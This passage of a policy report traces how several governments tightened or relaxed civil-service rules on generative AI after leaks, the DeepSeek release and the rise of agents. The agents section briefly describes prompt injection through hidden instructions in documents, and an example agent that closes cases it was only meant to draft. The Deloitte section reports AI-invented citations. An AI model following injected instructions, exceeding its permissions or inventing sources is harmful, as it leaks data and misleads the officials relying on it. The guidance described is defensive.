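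The authority itself attributed these measures to the breach, so here too the cause is stated explicitly. But the ban on putting flood victims' health details into a personal chatbot account did not need tightening, and staff had to follow much the same rule as before, with less opportunity to break it. Comparing the written provisions would mostly show added controls inside one agency and no change for the rest of the state.

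### Deloitte's report and the acting US cyber chief

Deloitte's mistakes came to light after its report was published, so officials could not investigate them in private first. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) had hired the consultancy in December 2024 to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers on welfare. The department published the report on 4 July 2025, and critics pointed out the errors in August, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, told news outlets that the report was full of invented references. It also contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment (Fortune, 2025).

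After a press enquiry, a senior official at DEWR called the allegations "serious" and asked Deloitte for an answer by the end of the day. A corrected version of the report appeared on 3 October, with an added disclosure that Deloitte had used Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's business service for running OpenAI's models. Deloitte (2025) apologised in a letter dated 14 October. It refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract that CFO Dive puts at about A$440,000.

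Australia's rules on staff use of public AI tools would have helped little here, because the author was a supplier and the tool was not a public chatbot. The government used the remedies it had against a supplier, the correction and the refund. On 8 October, senators questioned the finance department about consultants' use of AI, according to the Senate Finance and Public Administration Legislation Committee's *Supplementary Budget Estimates 2025–26* (2025). The committee released the Digital Transformation Agency from the same hearing, so senators did not question the agency that was about to publish new AI guidance.

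On 2 December the agency published guidance on buying AI. DTA (2025) presented it as one of the tasks that the government's AI Plan for the public service had assigned to the agency. The only evidence that Deloitte's errors prompted the guidance is its timing, and the government gave a different reason.

The American incident did not cause the Department of Homeland Security to withdraw commercial chatbots, because the withdrawal came first. It took place in May 2025, the month Madhu Gottumukkala became acting head of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Gottumukkala requested and received special permission to use ChatGPT. In January 2026 Politico reported, according to a summary by Public TV, that the acting director had uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only". Monitoring systems raised several alerts in the first week of August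 2025 alone, and senior officials reviewed the possible damage.

CISA gave a milder account. Its spokeswoman said Gottumukkala had used ChatGPT briefly under the department's controls and last used it in mid-July. The August alerts may have concerned earlier uploads, or one of the accounts may be wrong about the dates.

The department's block came before the uploads, so the leak did not cause it. CISA apparently did not tighten its rule afterwards. In January 2026 it still blocked ChatGPT by default and allowed exceptions, even though an exception had made these uploads possible. Homeland Security's policy on exposed official documents does require an investigation, after which the department can retrain the employee responsible or suspend or revoke their security clearance.

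When a rule already forbids the conduct behind an incident, officials can blame a person and tighten enforcement, as in New South Wales, or leave the rules alone, as CISA seems to have done. In Victoria, the incident exposed a gap in the rules, and staff got their first specific ones within about a year. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the responses match whether a rule already forbade the conduct better than they match how serious the leak was.

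### The Australian guidance of 13 October 2025

The Digital Transformation Agency replaced its 2023 guidance on public tools seven days after New South Wales disclosed the breach of flood victims' data. Judging only by the dates, the change looks like a reaction to the breach.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–15 March | The contractor uploads the spreadsheet |
| 7 July | The state minister is formally told |
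| 3 October | A corrected Deloitte report appears |
| 6 October | New South Wales discloses the breach |
| 7 October | The federal Department of Home Affairs publishes its advisory on routine (OFFICIAL) information |
| 8 October | Senators ask about Deloitte's use of AI |
| 13 October | The Digital Transformation Agency replaces the 2023 guidance |

None of the main public documents links the breach to the guidance. When the Digital Transformation Agency announced the guidance, it gave reasons such as growing demand within government and did not mention the breach or any other incident. The Reconstruction Authority is also a state body, while the guidance applies to federal agencies.

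The date drafting began is not public, but it must have been well before 6 October, because the agency based the text on "input from across government", which takes longer than a week to collect. The advisory of 7 October is even harder to explain as a reaction. According to iTnews, Home Affairs had consulted the Digital Transformation Agency and the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security and intelligence agency. iTnews' *Gov reveals AI plan as Home Affairs pursues industry briefings* notes that it had also assessed OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials could not have done all this in the one day between the disclosure and the advisory, especially as that day was a public holiday in Canberra.

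Federal officials might have heard about the breach privately before October, since the state minister knew by July. If they had, the new text would probably reflect it. The most likely sign is the Digital Transformation Agency's suggestion that agencies use upload blockers and tools that detect data leaving their systems, which might have stopped the spreadsheet. But these are standard security measures, and the agency recommended them as a way of opening up access.

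The main change also went in the wrong direction for a response to the breach, because it let federal staff enter unreleased routine information into public tools more freely. The flood victims' health and contact details stayed off limits, as they had been since 2023. A government alarmed by the breach would probably not have relaxed a related rule that same week unless it thought bans were driving staff to unapproved tools. The agency did make that argument, but it did not cite the contractor's personal account, which would have been a good example of hidden use.

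The breach very probably did not trigger the guidance, and at most it could have moved the publication date by a few days. The corrected Deloitte report had also appeared only ten days before the guidance, so the timing alone would fit either incident as the cause.

### Stricter rules without an incident

Several governments adopted stricter rules where nothing had gone wrong, which suggests that incidents were not the main cause. Australia's Home Affairs department blocked ChatGPT in 2023 before it had asked staff how they were using it, and the US Environmental Protection Agency justified its own block by the risk of a breach rather than an actual one. Homeland Security's memo of May 2025 came before Gottumukkala's uploads. Australia's order against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek was also a precaution. Digital Policy Alert's *Department of Home Affairs adopted order blocking use of DeepSeek*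 dates it to 4 February 2025.

Officials probably imposed some of these blocks in response to leaks elsewhere, or to leaks they could imagine. But security officials always worry about leaks, so that worry cannot explain why a rule changed in a particular month. Testing whether an incident led to a rule requires identifying the incident and showing that the officials who wrote the rule knew about it.

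### Triggers and occasions

Sometimes an incident only speeds up a change that officials had already planned, or gives them a good public reason for it. A draft from before the incident, or a record that officials had considered and rejected a stricter rule, would be good evidence of what they would have done without the incident. The content of the new rule also helps, because a provision written in response to an incident should address how the incident happened.

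The Victorian block passes most of these tests. The department could have blocked ChatGPT but had not. The order applied to child protection staff, and OVIC explained at length how the court report had led to it. But OVIC also had wider aims. In deciding whether to investigate, it considered the likely educational effect on other agencies, because AI use was spreading through the public sector. The order also banned Microsoft 365 Copilot, which went beyond anything the worker had done.

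The cause of the department's October 2023 guidance is harder to determine. The guidance closely matches the federal wording, so it is plausible that the department had a draft before the lawyer raised the alarm. In that case, the incident may only have sped up the work.

The Australian guidance on buying AI raises the same problem. The Digital Transformation Agency had to write it because of the AI Plan, but Deloitte's errors could still have shaped the text. The agency's rules on public tools already covered contractors and consultants, and after those rules were published, the law firm Mallesons advised agencies to review their contracts with both. A draft of the buying guidance from before August 2025, when the errors came to light, would help show whether they influenced it. If the draft already dealt with consultants who use AI, the Deloitte report at most gave officials an example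 to cite, but if that part was added later, the report probably changed the rule.

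## New models: DeepSeek, reasoning models and agents

Officials write rules for the AI products they know. In 2023 these were usually websites where an employee typed a question and read the answer, so the rules covered what to type and how far to trust the reply. A new product may do things the drafters never considered, such as sending an email by itself, or come from a company they did not expect staff to use. It may also make a factual statement in the guidance untrue. The old rules then stay in force but don't tell staff what they need to know, so officials have to write more guidance.

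Japan best fits the explanation that new models prompted revisions. Japan's Digital Agency (2025) described the guideline that the government approved on 27 May 2025 as a response to the development of AI technology and its rapid spread. According to the OECD, this first edition covered only AI that generates text, because officials could not anticipate every use and chose to widen the scope in stages. The revision they were preparing in February 2026 extended it to systems that accept images or produce images and speech. When the government approved version 2.0 on 12 June 2026, Japan's Digital Agency (2026) listed advances in generative AI first among its reasons, followed by wider use and by legal and policy developments. The change in scope matches the first reason.

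New technology does not explain the whole revision, however. According to CADE's *Japan updates government guidelines for generative AI procurement and use* (2026), version 2.0 also strengthened oversight requirements and added procedures for high-risk projects, which a government could want for text tools too.

### DeepSeek and the bans of 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that roughly matched the best American models on many tests of mathematics and programming. Anyone could download and run the model, or use it through DeepSeek's free website and phone app. DeepSeek reported that a recent model had cost US$5.6 million, excluding earlier research, which was a small fraction of what its American rivals were thought to spend. Shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell sharply.

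Several governments told their staff to stop using DeepSeek within three weeks, and others followed later.

| Government | Date in 2025 | Action | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 31 January | Barred government departments from using DeepSeek | Chinese product, data sent across borders, leaks |
| Australia | 4 February | Ordered agencies to block and remove it | Data collection, exposure to a foreign government's orders |
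| South Korea | 4–6 February | Urged caution with all generative AI, after which several ministries blocked DeepSeek | Security, possible leaks of personal information |
| Canada | 6 February | Restricted it on some phones and urged other departments to do the same | Collection and retention of personal information |
| Czech Republic | 9 July | Banned it on state devices, with 30 days to comply | Chinese law, weak security, Chinese hacking |

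Australia could act quickly because it already had the legal means. Under the Protective Security Policy Framework, the head of the Department of Home Affairs can issue a direction after considering advice from the government's technical authorities, and agency heads must follow it. The department's *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* lists the DeepSeek order as the first direction of 2025. It required agencies to prevent staff from opening, using or installing DeepSeek's products on government systems and devices, and to remove any they found. Staff could still use DeepSeek on private devices.

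Stephanie Foster, the department's secretary, objected to DeepSeek's "extensive collection of data" and to the risk that a foreign government could demand that data in ways that conflict with Australian law. According to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*, only agencies with national security or regulatory functions, including law enforcement, could seek an exemption. The 2023 TikTok ban was more lenient, since a security chief could approve an exemption for any "legitimate business reason".

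### Capability, country of origin or data handling

None of these governments objected that R1 was too capable, and the exemptions also make capability an unlikely reason for the restrictions. The South Australian Government (2025) and the Victorian Government's *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services* both exempt open-source models that an agency runs on a government system, if the whole codebase is open to inspection and the agency takes suitable precautions. The Czech government makes a similar exception for models that cannot contact DeepSeek's servers. An agency that runs R1 on its own server has the same Chinese model with the same abilities, but DeepSeek never receives the prompts.

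The condition about inspecting the codebase suits ordinary software better than a language model, whose answers depend mostly on billions of learned numbers that nobody can read the way they read code. The exemptions therefore address where the data goes much more than what the model might write.

Data handling alone cannot explain the DeepSeek bans, because American chatbots also store what people type. The Western Australian government told agencies that its position on DeepSeek did not extend to other AI products (WA Government, 2025). South Korean officials said their government had urged caution with services including DeepSeek and ChatGPT (Reuters, *South Korean ministries block DeepSeek on security concerns, officials say*, 2025). The foreign, defence and trade ministries blocked DeepSeek the next day (The Korea Times, 2025).

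With DeepSeek, the difference was who could demand the data. In its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025), the Czech cyber security agency NÚKIB cited a 2017 Chinese law that requires every organisation to support national intelligence work. It also cited technical faults, including an app that sent some data unencrypted and an unsecured database that exposed chat histories days after R1's launch. The agency mentioned censorship of subjects such as Tiananmen Square, but expressly excluded it from its justification for the warning.

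Governments gave different weight to a product's origin and its handling of data. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk* relies heavily on origin, applying 2019 principles that restrict products considered a danger to national cyber security. Global News' *DeepSeek banned on some Canadian government devices over privacy fears* (2025) reports that Canada's chief information officer, Dominic Rochon, gave privacy reasons and called the restriction precautionary. Australia considered both. Its Home Affairs department banned products from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky 17 days after banning DeepSeek, and in October 2025 it ordered agencies to remove everything on a general "deny list", citing foreign interference, espionage and sabotage. The DeepSeek ban fits better with these orders on foreign technology than with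 the country's guidance on AI.

Capability still helps explain the timing. DeepSeek had published models since 2023 without any of these governments banning it by name. R1 made the company famous, and staff might well install a free app that worked about as well as a paid American one. That gave officials a reason to act in early February, and they based their response on the app's data practices and Chinese origin.

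The Czech ban on DeepSeek came more slowly, in July 2025, nearly six months after R1's release. By then the country's cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, could point to ten countries and territories that had already acted, including the Netherlands. NÚKIB (2025) also quoted its director on the recent attribution of an attack on the Czech foreign ministry to a group linked to China. Other governments' decisions and this hacking case, which had nothing to do with AI, explain the timing of the ban better than R1's release does.

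Most of the governments that banned DeepSeek added it to a list of forbidden suppliers and did not change their rules for using other chatbots. Taiwan's rules already kept confidential and personal information out of all generative AI, and Australia's interim guidance stayed in place for another eight months.

### The playbook's sentence about reasoning

R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before it answers. It can try an approach, detect a mistake and start again, which helps most with mathematics, code and other multi-step tasks. OpenAI had sold access to such a model, o1-preview, since 12 September 2024.

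Five months after that, on 10 February 2025, the UK Government (2025) published its AI Playbook for the public sector. Under the first of its ten principles, it told staff that "AI systems currently lack reasoning and contextual awareness". According to the update log, officials had reviewed the principles for this edition, so they had a chance to correct the sentence.

They may have missed it because a text with many contributors takes a long time to draft. The playbook thanks contributors from 19 central government departments and units, along with other public bodies, universities and four technology companies. It lists one department as the Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities, a name dropped in July 2024, so some of the work was probably done before OpenAI released o1-preview.

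The sentence is defensible if "reasoning" means human understanding, but few readers would take it that way. The same government used the word in its ordinary technical sense in an article on agents. The December 2025 version of that article describes language models as having "reasoning and discovery abilities". Both texts were then on the government's website, and an official who read both would not know which to believe.

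The playbook's next sentence has held up better. It warns that AI systems "are not guaranteed to be accurate", which was also true of reasoning models and supports the duty to test outputs just as well. An official who has watched a chatbot work through a budget calculation step by step knows that the first claim is wrong and may take the rest of the advice less seriously. Canada's guide has a similar problem with its ChatGPT-3.5 example, though an example that names an old model is less misleading than a general claim about all AI.

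By 2026, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency was suggesting that agencies oversee AI agents by asking models to think step by step and keeping the written steps as a record of how an agent reached a decision. It advised using a different kind of record if the steps might reveal personal information. The steps can also differ from the process that produced the answer, so they are useful evidence but not a complete explanation.

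### Agents and rules written for chatbots

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as email, a calendar or a database, so that it can choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. In October 2024 Anthropic offered developers a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and in January 2025 OpenAI released its Operator agent.

The UK covered agents early, publishing its first four articles on them on 22 April 2025 in *AI Insights*, a UK Government technical series. Officials had moved the advice on building AI from the playbook to this series so they could change it more often. The Government Digital Service promised new articles every two months and had made five additions by 18 December 2025, roughly the promised rate. Here, planned review helped the guidance keep up with technology, though the articles are only advisory.

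The UK Government's *AI Insights* includes an article on agents that staff without programming skills build inside office software. The March 2026 version recommends that staff start with simple, predictable tasks, test the agent before it has access to live data, and get written approval from a manager. The department should then list the agent in an inventory and monitor it. The article also suggests that it may be right to forbid an agent from sending reports to a group email address, because its creator cannot know who is in the group at any given time.

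Other governments issued most of their guidance on agents in 2026:

- On 1 May, cyber security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published joint advice that covers government as well as industry, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Six international cybersecurity agencies published guidance on careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026).
- The same month, Canada published a separate guide to agents.
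- On 4 June, Australia added a section on agents to its technical standard for AI. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) explained that the systems were moving "from experimentation to operational use".
- On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate published advice on using agents in cyber defence. According to Digital Policy Alert, it did so following testing by OpenAI.

The last of these links guidance to a demonstrated ability more directly than any other document here, but it is for network defenders rather than ordinary staff.

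The duty to check every output is the chatbot rule that fits agents worst. In October 2025 Australia still told staff to check the output of public tools for accuracy, fairness and bias, as Pollock reported. This works when the output is a paragraph that an official reads before using it. An agent may send an email or change a record before anyone looks, and a task can involve dozens of such steps. Requiring approval for each step restores the check but takes a lot of staff time. If an agent handles 400 requests a day and a person spends one minute approving each, the approvals take nearly seven hours, and the person probably gives the last hundred little thought.

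The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* calls for a human check whenever an agent sends, publishes or approves something, spends money, or changes a record, unless the likely effect is small and the action is easy to reverse. It also tells departments to plan for reviewer fatigue and to specify who will do the checking. In one example, an agent that should only draft replies begins closing clients' cases during a busy period. Part of the remedy is to deny the agent permission to change a case's status and to pause it automatically if it tries.

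Australia distinguishes three levels of oversight: a person approves an action beforehand, watches in real time with the power to stop it, or examines a sample afterwards. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests prior approval for sensitive actions such as payments and mass notifications. It requires agencies to use one of the first two levels, so sampling can only be a supplement. The British playbook had already allowed something similar for public chatbots, whose replies nobody can read in advance, by moving human control to testing, monitoring and users' complaints.

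Rules about what staff may type into a tool also fit agents badly, because an agent with access to a department's files can fetch and use sensitive information that the employee never entered. Canada therefore limits what the agent can read and which tools it can operate, starting with read-only access where possible. It also warns about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the AI in a document or web page. In Canada's example, an agent scanning documents follows such instructions and shares information it should have kept private, which could happen even if the employee typed nothing sensitive.

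Agents also make responsibility harder to assign. Under the 2023 rules, chatbot users were responsible for the results, and they were normally at the keyboard. An agent can keep working after its owner has changed jobs. Canada requires each agent to have a named owner and tells departments to pause, reassign or deactivate the agent when that person leaves.

Even so, the new texts mostly add to the old ones. Canada kept the principles of its generative AI guide and added two more for agents, which cover limits on their autonomy and the ability to recover from their mistakes. Australia kept every requirement of its existing technical standard. The rules for an employee who asks a chatbot to shorten a letter stayed much the same.

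### Release dates and revision dates

If new models determined when governments revised their guidance, revisions should follow notable releases after a fairly consistent delay. The table lists eight prominent releases and the central guidance that the governments covered here issued or revised between each release and the next. It leaves out the bans on DeepSeek.

| Release | Date | New or revised guidance before the next release | Time to the first |
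|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 14 March 2023 | First rules in several countries, but no revision | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | 6 November 2023 | Australia (22 November), UK (January 2024), Canada (winter 2024) | 16 days |
| Claude 3 (Anthropic) | 4 March 2024 | US M-24-10 (28 March) | 24 days |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | Australia's binding policy (1 September) | 111 days |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 12 September 2024 | US purchasing memorandum (24 September) | 12 days |
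| R1 (DeepSeek) | 20 January 2025 | New Zealand and UK (February), US and Netherlands (April), Ireland and Japan (May) | About two weeks |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | Australia (13 October) | 67 days |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | 18 November 2025 | US M-26-04 and version 2.0 of Australia's policy (December) | 23 days |

Five of the seven intervals are shorter than a month, which is too short for governments to have written the texts in response to the releases. OMB had published a draft of M-24-10 four months before Claude 3 was released. Three days after R1 appeared, Trump ordered the rewrite that became M-25-21, but he did so to replace Biden's policy. New Zealand expanded its interim guidance in response to feedback from agencies, according to the New Zealand Government's *Government Chief Digital Officer’s role in artificial intelligence (AI)*. Releases are so frequent that most of these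 short intervals are probably coincidence.

Governments named DeepSeek as a supplier within 11 days but took months or years to cover new abilities. The UK covered agents about six months after Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, while Canada and Australia took about 19 months. ChatGPT could discuss images and speak from September 2023, but Japan's guideline remained limited to text until 2026. A single security official can decide to block a website, but writing rules for a new kind of system requires experience with it and agreement among many departments.

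New abilities therefore explain some of what governments added to their guidance, especially on agents and images, but they explain little about the central rules and almost nothing about when governments made general revisions. Agencies had no reason to relax their limits on sensitive information when a better model came with the same consumer terms. Guidance still required users to check outputs in late 2025, as it had in 2023, even though the models made far fewer mistakes.

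## Why two restrictions on public chatbots were relaxed

Some governments relaxed their limits on public tools, though better models gave officials little reason to do so. They may have done it because officials learned that the first rule was too strict, bought tools they trusted, found that staff were using public tools anyway, or came under pressure from politicians who wanted more AI in government.

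Each of these causes would probably lead to a different change. Officials who had learned from experience would loosen the provisions that users complained about and leave the rest alone. After signing a new contract for a tool, officials would loosen the rules for that tool and keep public tools restricted. If hidden use were widespread, they would quickly permit the public tools or offer a substitute. Under political pressure, they would change the rule soon after a new minister arrived or parliament voted, however well the old rule had worked.

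The Netherlands is a good place to compare them because its government publishes many of the internal notes ministers use to make decisions, along with the legal advice. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs benefits and state pensions, has not published such notes about its chatbot rule, but both versions of the rule are public and only a few lines long, so the change is easy to see.

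### The Dutch provisional position

The Dutch rule began with a question in March 2023, when a member of parliament from the PVV, a right-wing populist party, asked whether generative AI could help the government cope with a shortage of IT workers. The interior ministry, the Ministerie van BZK, sent a questionnaire to the heads of the government's IT services, and eight organisations replied. The ministry's *Rapport snelle doorlichting impact generatieve AI op (IT-) overheidspersoneel* (2023) concluded from the replies that many civil servants were already using public tools such as ChatGPT to write code, summarise documents and put texts into simpler Dutch. The organisations wanted rules soon, room to experiment and tools they could trust. Eight replies are too few to show how common this use was, and the ministry acknowledged that its picture might be incomplete.

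The ministry then asked for legal advice from the Landsadvocaat, the law firm that acts for the Dutch state. In *Gebruik generatieve AI-tools* (2023), the lawyers found nothing in EU data protection law that fundamentally prevents using generative AI, but they thought civil servants would usually have no legal basis for entering personal data. Their first recommendation was to avoid online tools until regulators had given more guidance. If the government did not want to go that far, it should at least keep out personal and confidential information by technical and organisational means, or allow only particular tools that avoided the additional legal risks. The lawyers considered only office tasks, such as looking up information or improving a text, and not decisions about citizens.

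The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the data protection authority, wanted a firmer rule than the officials' draft, which would "discourage" online generative AI for the time being unless suppliers met the legal requirements. In its *Concept-standpunt gebruik online generatieve AI Rijksoverheid* (2023), the authority objected that "discourage" seemed to let departments depart from the position. It advised the ministry to use its power to bind central government and state clearly that staff could not use these tools unless everyone involved could account for their compliance with data protection law. It also wanted the rule to cover pilots, and asked why it should apply only to central government when municipalities raised the same concerns.

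Some departments, however, had asked for room to experiment and for exceptions for certain purposes, according to Ministerie van BZK's *Nota StassBZK inz. Kamerbrief Voorlopig standpunt voor Rijksorganisaties* (2023), the internal note behind the decision.

Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary responsible for digital policy, announced the result on 11 December 2023 in Ministerie van BZK's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2023). Tools without a contract, such as ChatGPT, Bard and Midjourney, were "in principle" not allowed wherever their use risked breaking the law, unless both the supplier and the user could show that they complied. This position also covered pilots and was close to what the data protection authority had asked for.

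Contracted and in-house tools also faced a demanding procedure. Before each use, an organisation had to carry out at least a preliminary data protection impact assessment, which examines the risks to people whose data a system processes. It also had to assess the algorithm itself, for example with a Dutch questionnaire on human rights. Its chief information officer and data protection officer then had to advise on the results. A ministry that wanted to try a contracted chatbot on its published leaflets had to do all this even though the leaflets contained no personal data.

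State Secretary Van Huffelen described the position as a framework for using the technology and denied that it was a categorical ban. She called it provisional and promised a review at the end of 2024.

The letter had also promised that the next version would form part of a government-wide vision on generative AI. Rijksoverheid's *Overheidsbrede visie generatieve AI*, published in January 2024, repeated the position almost unchanged. It left out the words "in principle" but kept the exception for tools that demonstrably complied. It also committed the government to pilots in secure environments and to a practical guide.

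### Pilots outside the restriction

Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2025), a set of government answers to the Dutch lower house, lists nine promising pilots. The province of South Holland launched an internal chatbot in April 2024 as a safe alternative to public tools. Staff could upload documents to it, and the model was not trained on their conversations. North Brabant tested an assistant that answered officials' questions about nitrogen pollution and cited the document and page number for each answer. The municipality of Breda began a year-long trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot in autumn 2024.

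Provinces, municipalities or regional bodies ran all nine pilots, whereas the provisional position had covered only central government. The pilots could show ministers what the tools were good for, but they provided little evidence of how the restriction had worked. Central government organisations were also experimenting, usually in closed test environments, but the answers don't describe what those organisations learned.

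### What changed in April 2025

By early 2025 a new cabinet was in office and Zsolt Szabó had succeeded Van Huffelen. On 5 March officials asked Szabó to approve a revised position. They wrote in Ministerie van BZK's *Beslisnota Overheidsbreed standpunt inzet generatieve AI* (2025) that the revised position gave more room for innovation, partly by putting less emphasis on specific risk analyses. The government's chief information officers had passed it without debate in February, and the associations of municipalities and provinces had agreed to it.

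Szabó sent the position to parliament on 22 April. The table compares it, as set out in Ministerie van BZK's *Overheidsbreed standpunt voor de inzet van generatieve AI*, with the December 2023 position.

| Provision | December 2023 | April 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations covered | Central government | All levels of government | Tightened for provinces, municipalities and water boards |
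| Public tools | Forbidden in principle where use risks breaking the law, unless supplier and user can show compliance | Forbidden on consumer terms, even for individual use | Exception dropped |
| Risk analysis | Data protection and algorithm assessments for each use | Required, but the organisation chooses the method | Loosened |
| Advice before use | From the chief information officer and data protection officer | The right people must take part in the decision | Loosened |
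| Exploring new systems | Same conditions as other uses | Allowed in a controlled test environment without sensitive or confidential data | Loosened |
| Purpose | No separate requirement | Organisation must make the purpose clear | Added |
| Supplier agreements | Government's standard IT purchasing terms | Specific agreements, for example on sharing and keeping data and on training models with prompts | More detailed |
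| Open-source tools | Preferred | Preferred where possible and safe | Kept |
| European tools | No preference | Recommended | Added |
| AI built into search engines | Not mentioned | Staff should use it conscientiously | Added |

The Dutch government therefore relaxed its rules on public chatbots such as the free version of ChatGPT, but staff still did not have permission to use them. The trade publication Computable wrote that civil servants could now go all out within the law and some other conditions. This overstates the change, though the article also mentions the ban on consumer software.

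The row on public tools may exaggerate how much changed. In August 2025 the government told parliament that the old position had also barred central government staff from using tools on consumer terms. The 2023 exception had been narrow, since few users of a free chatbot could show that its supplier complied with the law. Dropping it made the rule easier to understand, which the data protection authority had wanted from the start.

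The national position had not applied to municipalities, provinces and water boards, although data protection law had. A municipality that had let its staff use free chatbots for harmless questions had to stop under the April text. The decision note gave government bodies until the end of 2025 to comply, a sensible concession to organisations that had not been covered before.

The ministry that wanted to test a chatbot on leaflets benefited most. It still had to analyse the risks, but it could now choose a lighter method and did not have to send every case to the same two officials. If the chatbot processed citizens' letters, data protection law could still require the full assessment.

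### The Dutch government's reasons

Szabó gave the main reason in the covering letter, Ministerie van BZK's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). Government organisations had told the ministry that the 2023 position was unclear in places and often too restrictive. Szabó also attributed the change to pilots and experience outside government.

According to the more specific answers of August 2025, organisations had often read the provisional position as a complete ban, even though Van Huffelen had denied that it was one. They also found the two assessments very burdensome, especially for low-impact applications, and this discouraged them from exploring new tools. The April text loosened the provisions they had complained about, as the learning explanation predicts.

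Some departments had asked for exceptions and room to experiment before the provisional position existed, so their later complaint may partly have repeated that request. But nobody could have known in 2023 that organisations would misread the position as a ban, and the ministry needed some experience to find out which assessments were slowing them down, so learning explains those two points better than lobbying does.

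The timing fits a planned review, which Van Huffelen had promised for the end of 2024. The ministry consulted the other levels of government in late 2024 and early 2025. The back of the published text is dated 30 January 2025, which suggests that much of the drafting was finished by then. The position came out nearly four months late, a modest delay for a document that several levels of government had to approve.

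#### Contracts and hidden use

The ministry said it kept the ban on public tools because a government cannot make agreements with a supplier on consumer terms. The government said organisations should switch off any AI feature that a product offers only on those terms.

A new contract did not prompt the looser rules. The 2023 position already allowed contracted tools, subject to the assessments. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an obvious candidate for general office use, was still unavailable to much of central government after the change. The government's supplier managers had found four high risks in it and, in August 2025, were advising central organisations not to use it yet. They still had to assess further safeguards that Microsoft had offered.

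Hidden use affected how the ministry planned to carry out the rule more than what the rule allowed. The government admitted to parliament that it could not easily tell how many officials were using free tools despite the ban. It hoped that a safe alternative would draw them away, and left each organisation to decide whether to have websites blocked. Rijksoverheid's *Verantwoorde inzet van generatieve AI*, the non-binding guide published with the new position, also noted that government organisations were already using generative AI widely. In 2023, however, the discovery that staff were using public tools was followed by a restrictive rule. Hidden use can therefore lead to stricter or looser rules, and the Dutch papers do not cite it as a reason for loosening this one.

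#### A new state secretary

The timing gives some support to a political explanation. Szabó belonged to the PVV, the party whose member had asked in 2023 whether AI could make up for missing staff. The new cabinet also planned to cut spending on the civil service, so it had a reason to want faster work. But Van Huffelen, a member of the previous cabinet, had scheduled the review, and the government told parliament that generative AI was not a general solution to the cuts. Szabó also kept the ban on consumer tools and extended it to more organisations.

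Parliament does not seem to have been pushing for looser rules. In many of its 2025 questions, the committee sought more control. For example, it asked why the government recommended European tools rather than requiring them, and whether training would become a condition for using AI. It also asked why the new position put less emphasis on risk analyses. The government replied that it had added flexibility without reducing that emphasis.

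The March decision note had described "less emphasis on specific risk analyses" as a way to make room for innovation. That account and the answer to parliament can both be true, because organisations still had to analyse risks but could choose a different method. The answer alone, though, does not show how directly officials had linked the change to faster adoption.

### The British ban and its reversal

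In February 2024, the Department for Work and Pensions, which serves about 20 million people, updated its Acceptable Use Policy to ban public AI applications (Fortune, 2024). Two months earlier, it had described its approach to generative AI as "test and learn". The ban was stricter than the UK-wide guidance, which let civil servants use public tools under certain conditions.

The department reversed the ban in May 2025. Trendall (2025), in *DWP reverses ban on ChatGPT and other generative AI tools*, quotes both versions.

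| Subject | February 2024 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tools | Users "must not attempt to access public AI applications", on DWP business or approved devices | "Where accessible, users can use AI tools on DWP devices for official business" | Loosened |
| Approved internal tools | Users "can use approved private AI applications that sit within DWP systems" | Allowed by the same sentence as other AI tools | Kept |
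| DeepSeek | Covered by the general ban | "Users must not attempt to access DeepSeek AI on DWP devices" | Kept on DWP devices |

The new permission covers only the department's devices. The old ban also applied to DWP business on other equipment, such as a personal phone, which the new wording does not mention. Other security rules presumably still apply.

The effect of the change depends largely on the words "where accessible". The new sentence requires staff to follow a separate AI security policy that the department created earlier in 2025. That policy lets staff use approved tools, and any online tools they can open on DWP devices, if the work requires it. They need approval from a governance board before using sensitive or personal data, or code that the department has not released. A later web version, DWP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy*, adds that the department may initially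 block online tools and that staff can ask to have a site unblocked. They must also check the accuracy of what the tools produce.

An official may therefore find ChatGPT blocked and have to request access, as employees of the US General Services Administration did in 2023. The written rule changed from a ban to conditional permission, but that does not show how many people could then use a chatbot.

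A general government statement makes DWP's permission harder to interpret. In March 2025 the Home Office told parliament that the government used only "corporately assured" generative AI tools to process its information (Home Office, 2025). An official who asks a public chatbot how to write a spreadsheet formula complies with both DWP's policy and this statement, because the question contains no government information. Pasting in a routine internal memo might be acceptable under DWP's policy, but it would be consistent with the statement only if DWP had assured the tool.

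DWP kept its ban on DeepSeek while relaxing its ban on other public AI applications, so it no longer objected to them as a group. Trendall thought that DWP was the first British department to prohibit DeepSeek explicitly, after ministers elsewhere had declined to say whether they would. By May 2025 several other governments had acted against the company.

### Why the department changed its mind

According to Trendall, people understood the 2024 ban as a precaution, given how much sensitive personal information the department holds. The risk remained in 2025, because the department still held such records, including benefit claimants' medical histories. But it now controlled that risk with a policy that distinguished harmless uses from those needing approval.

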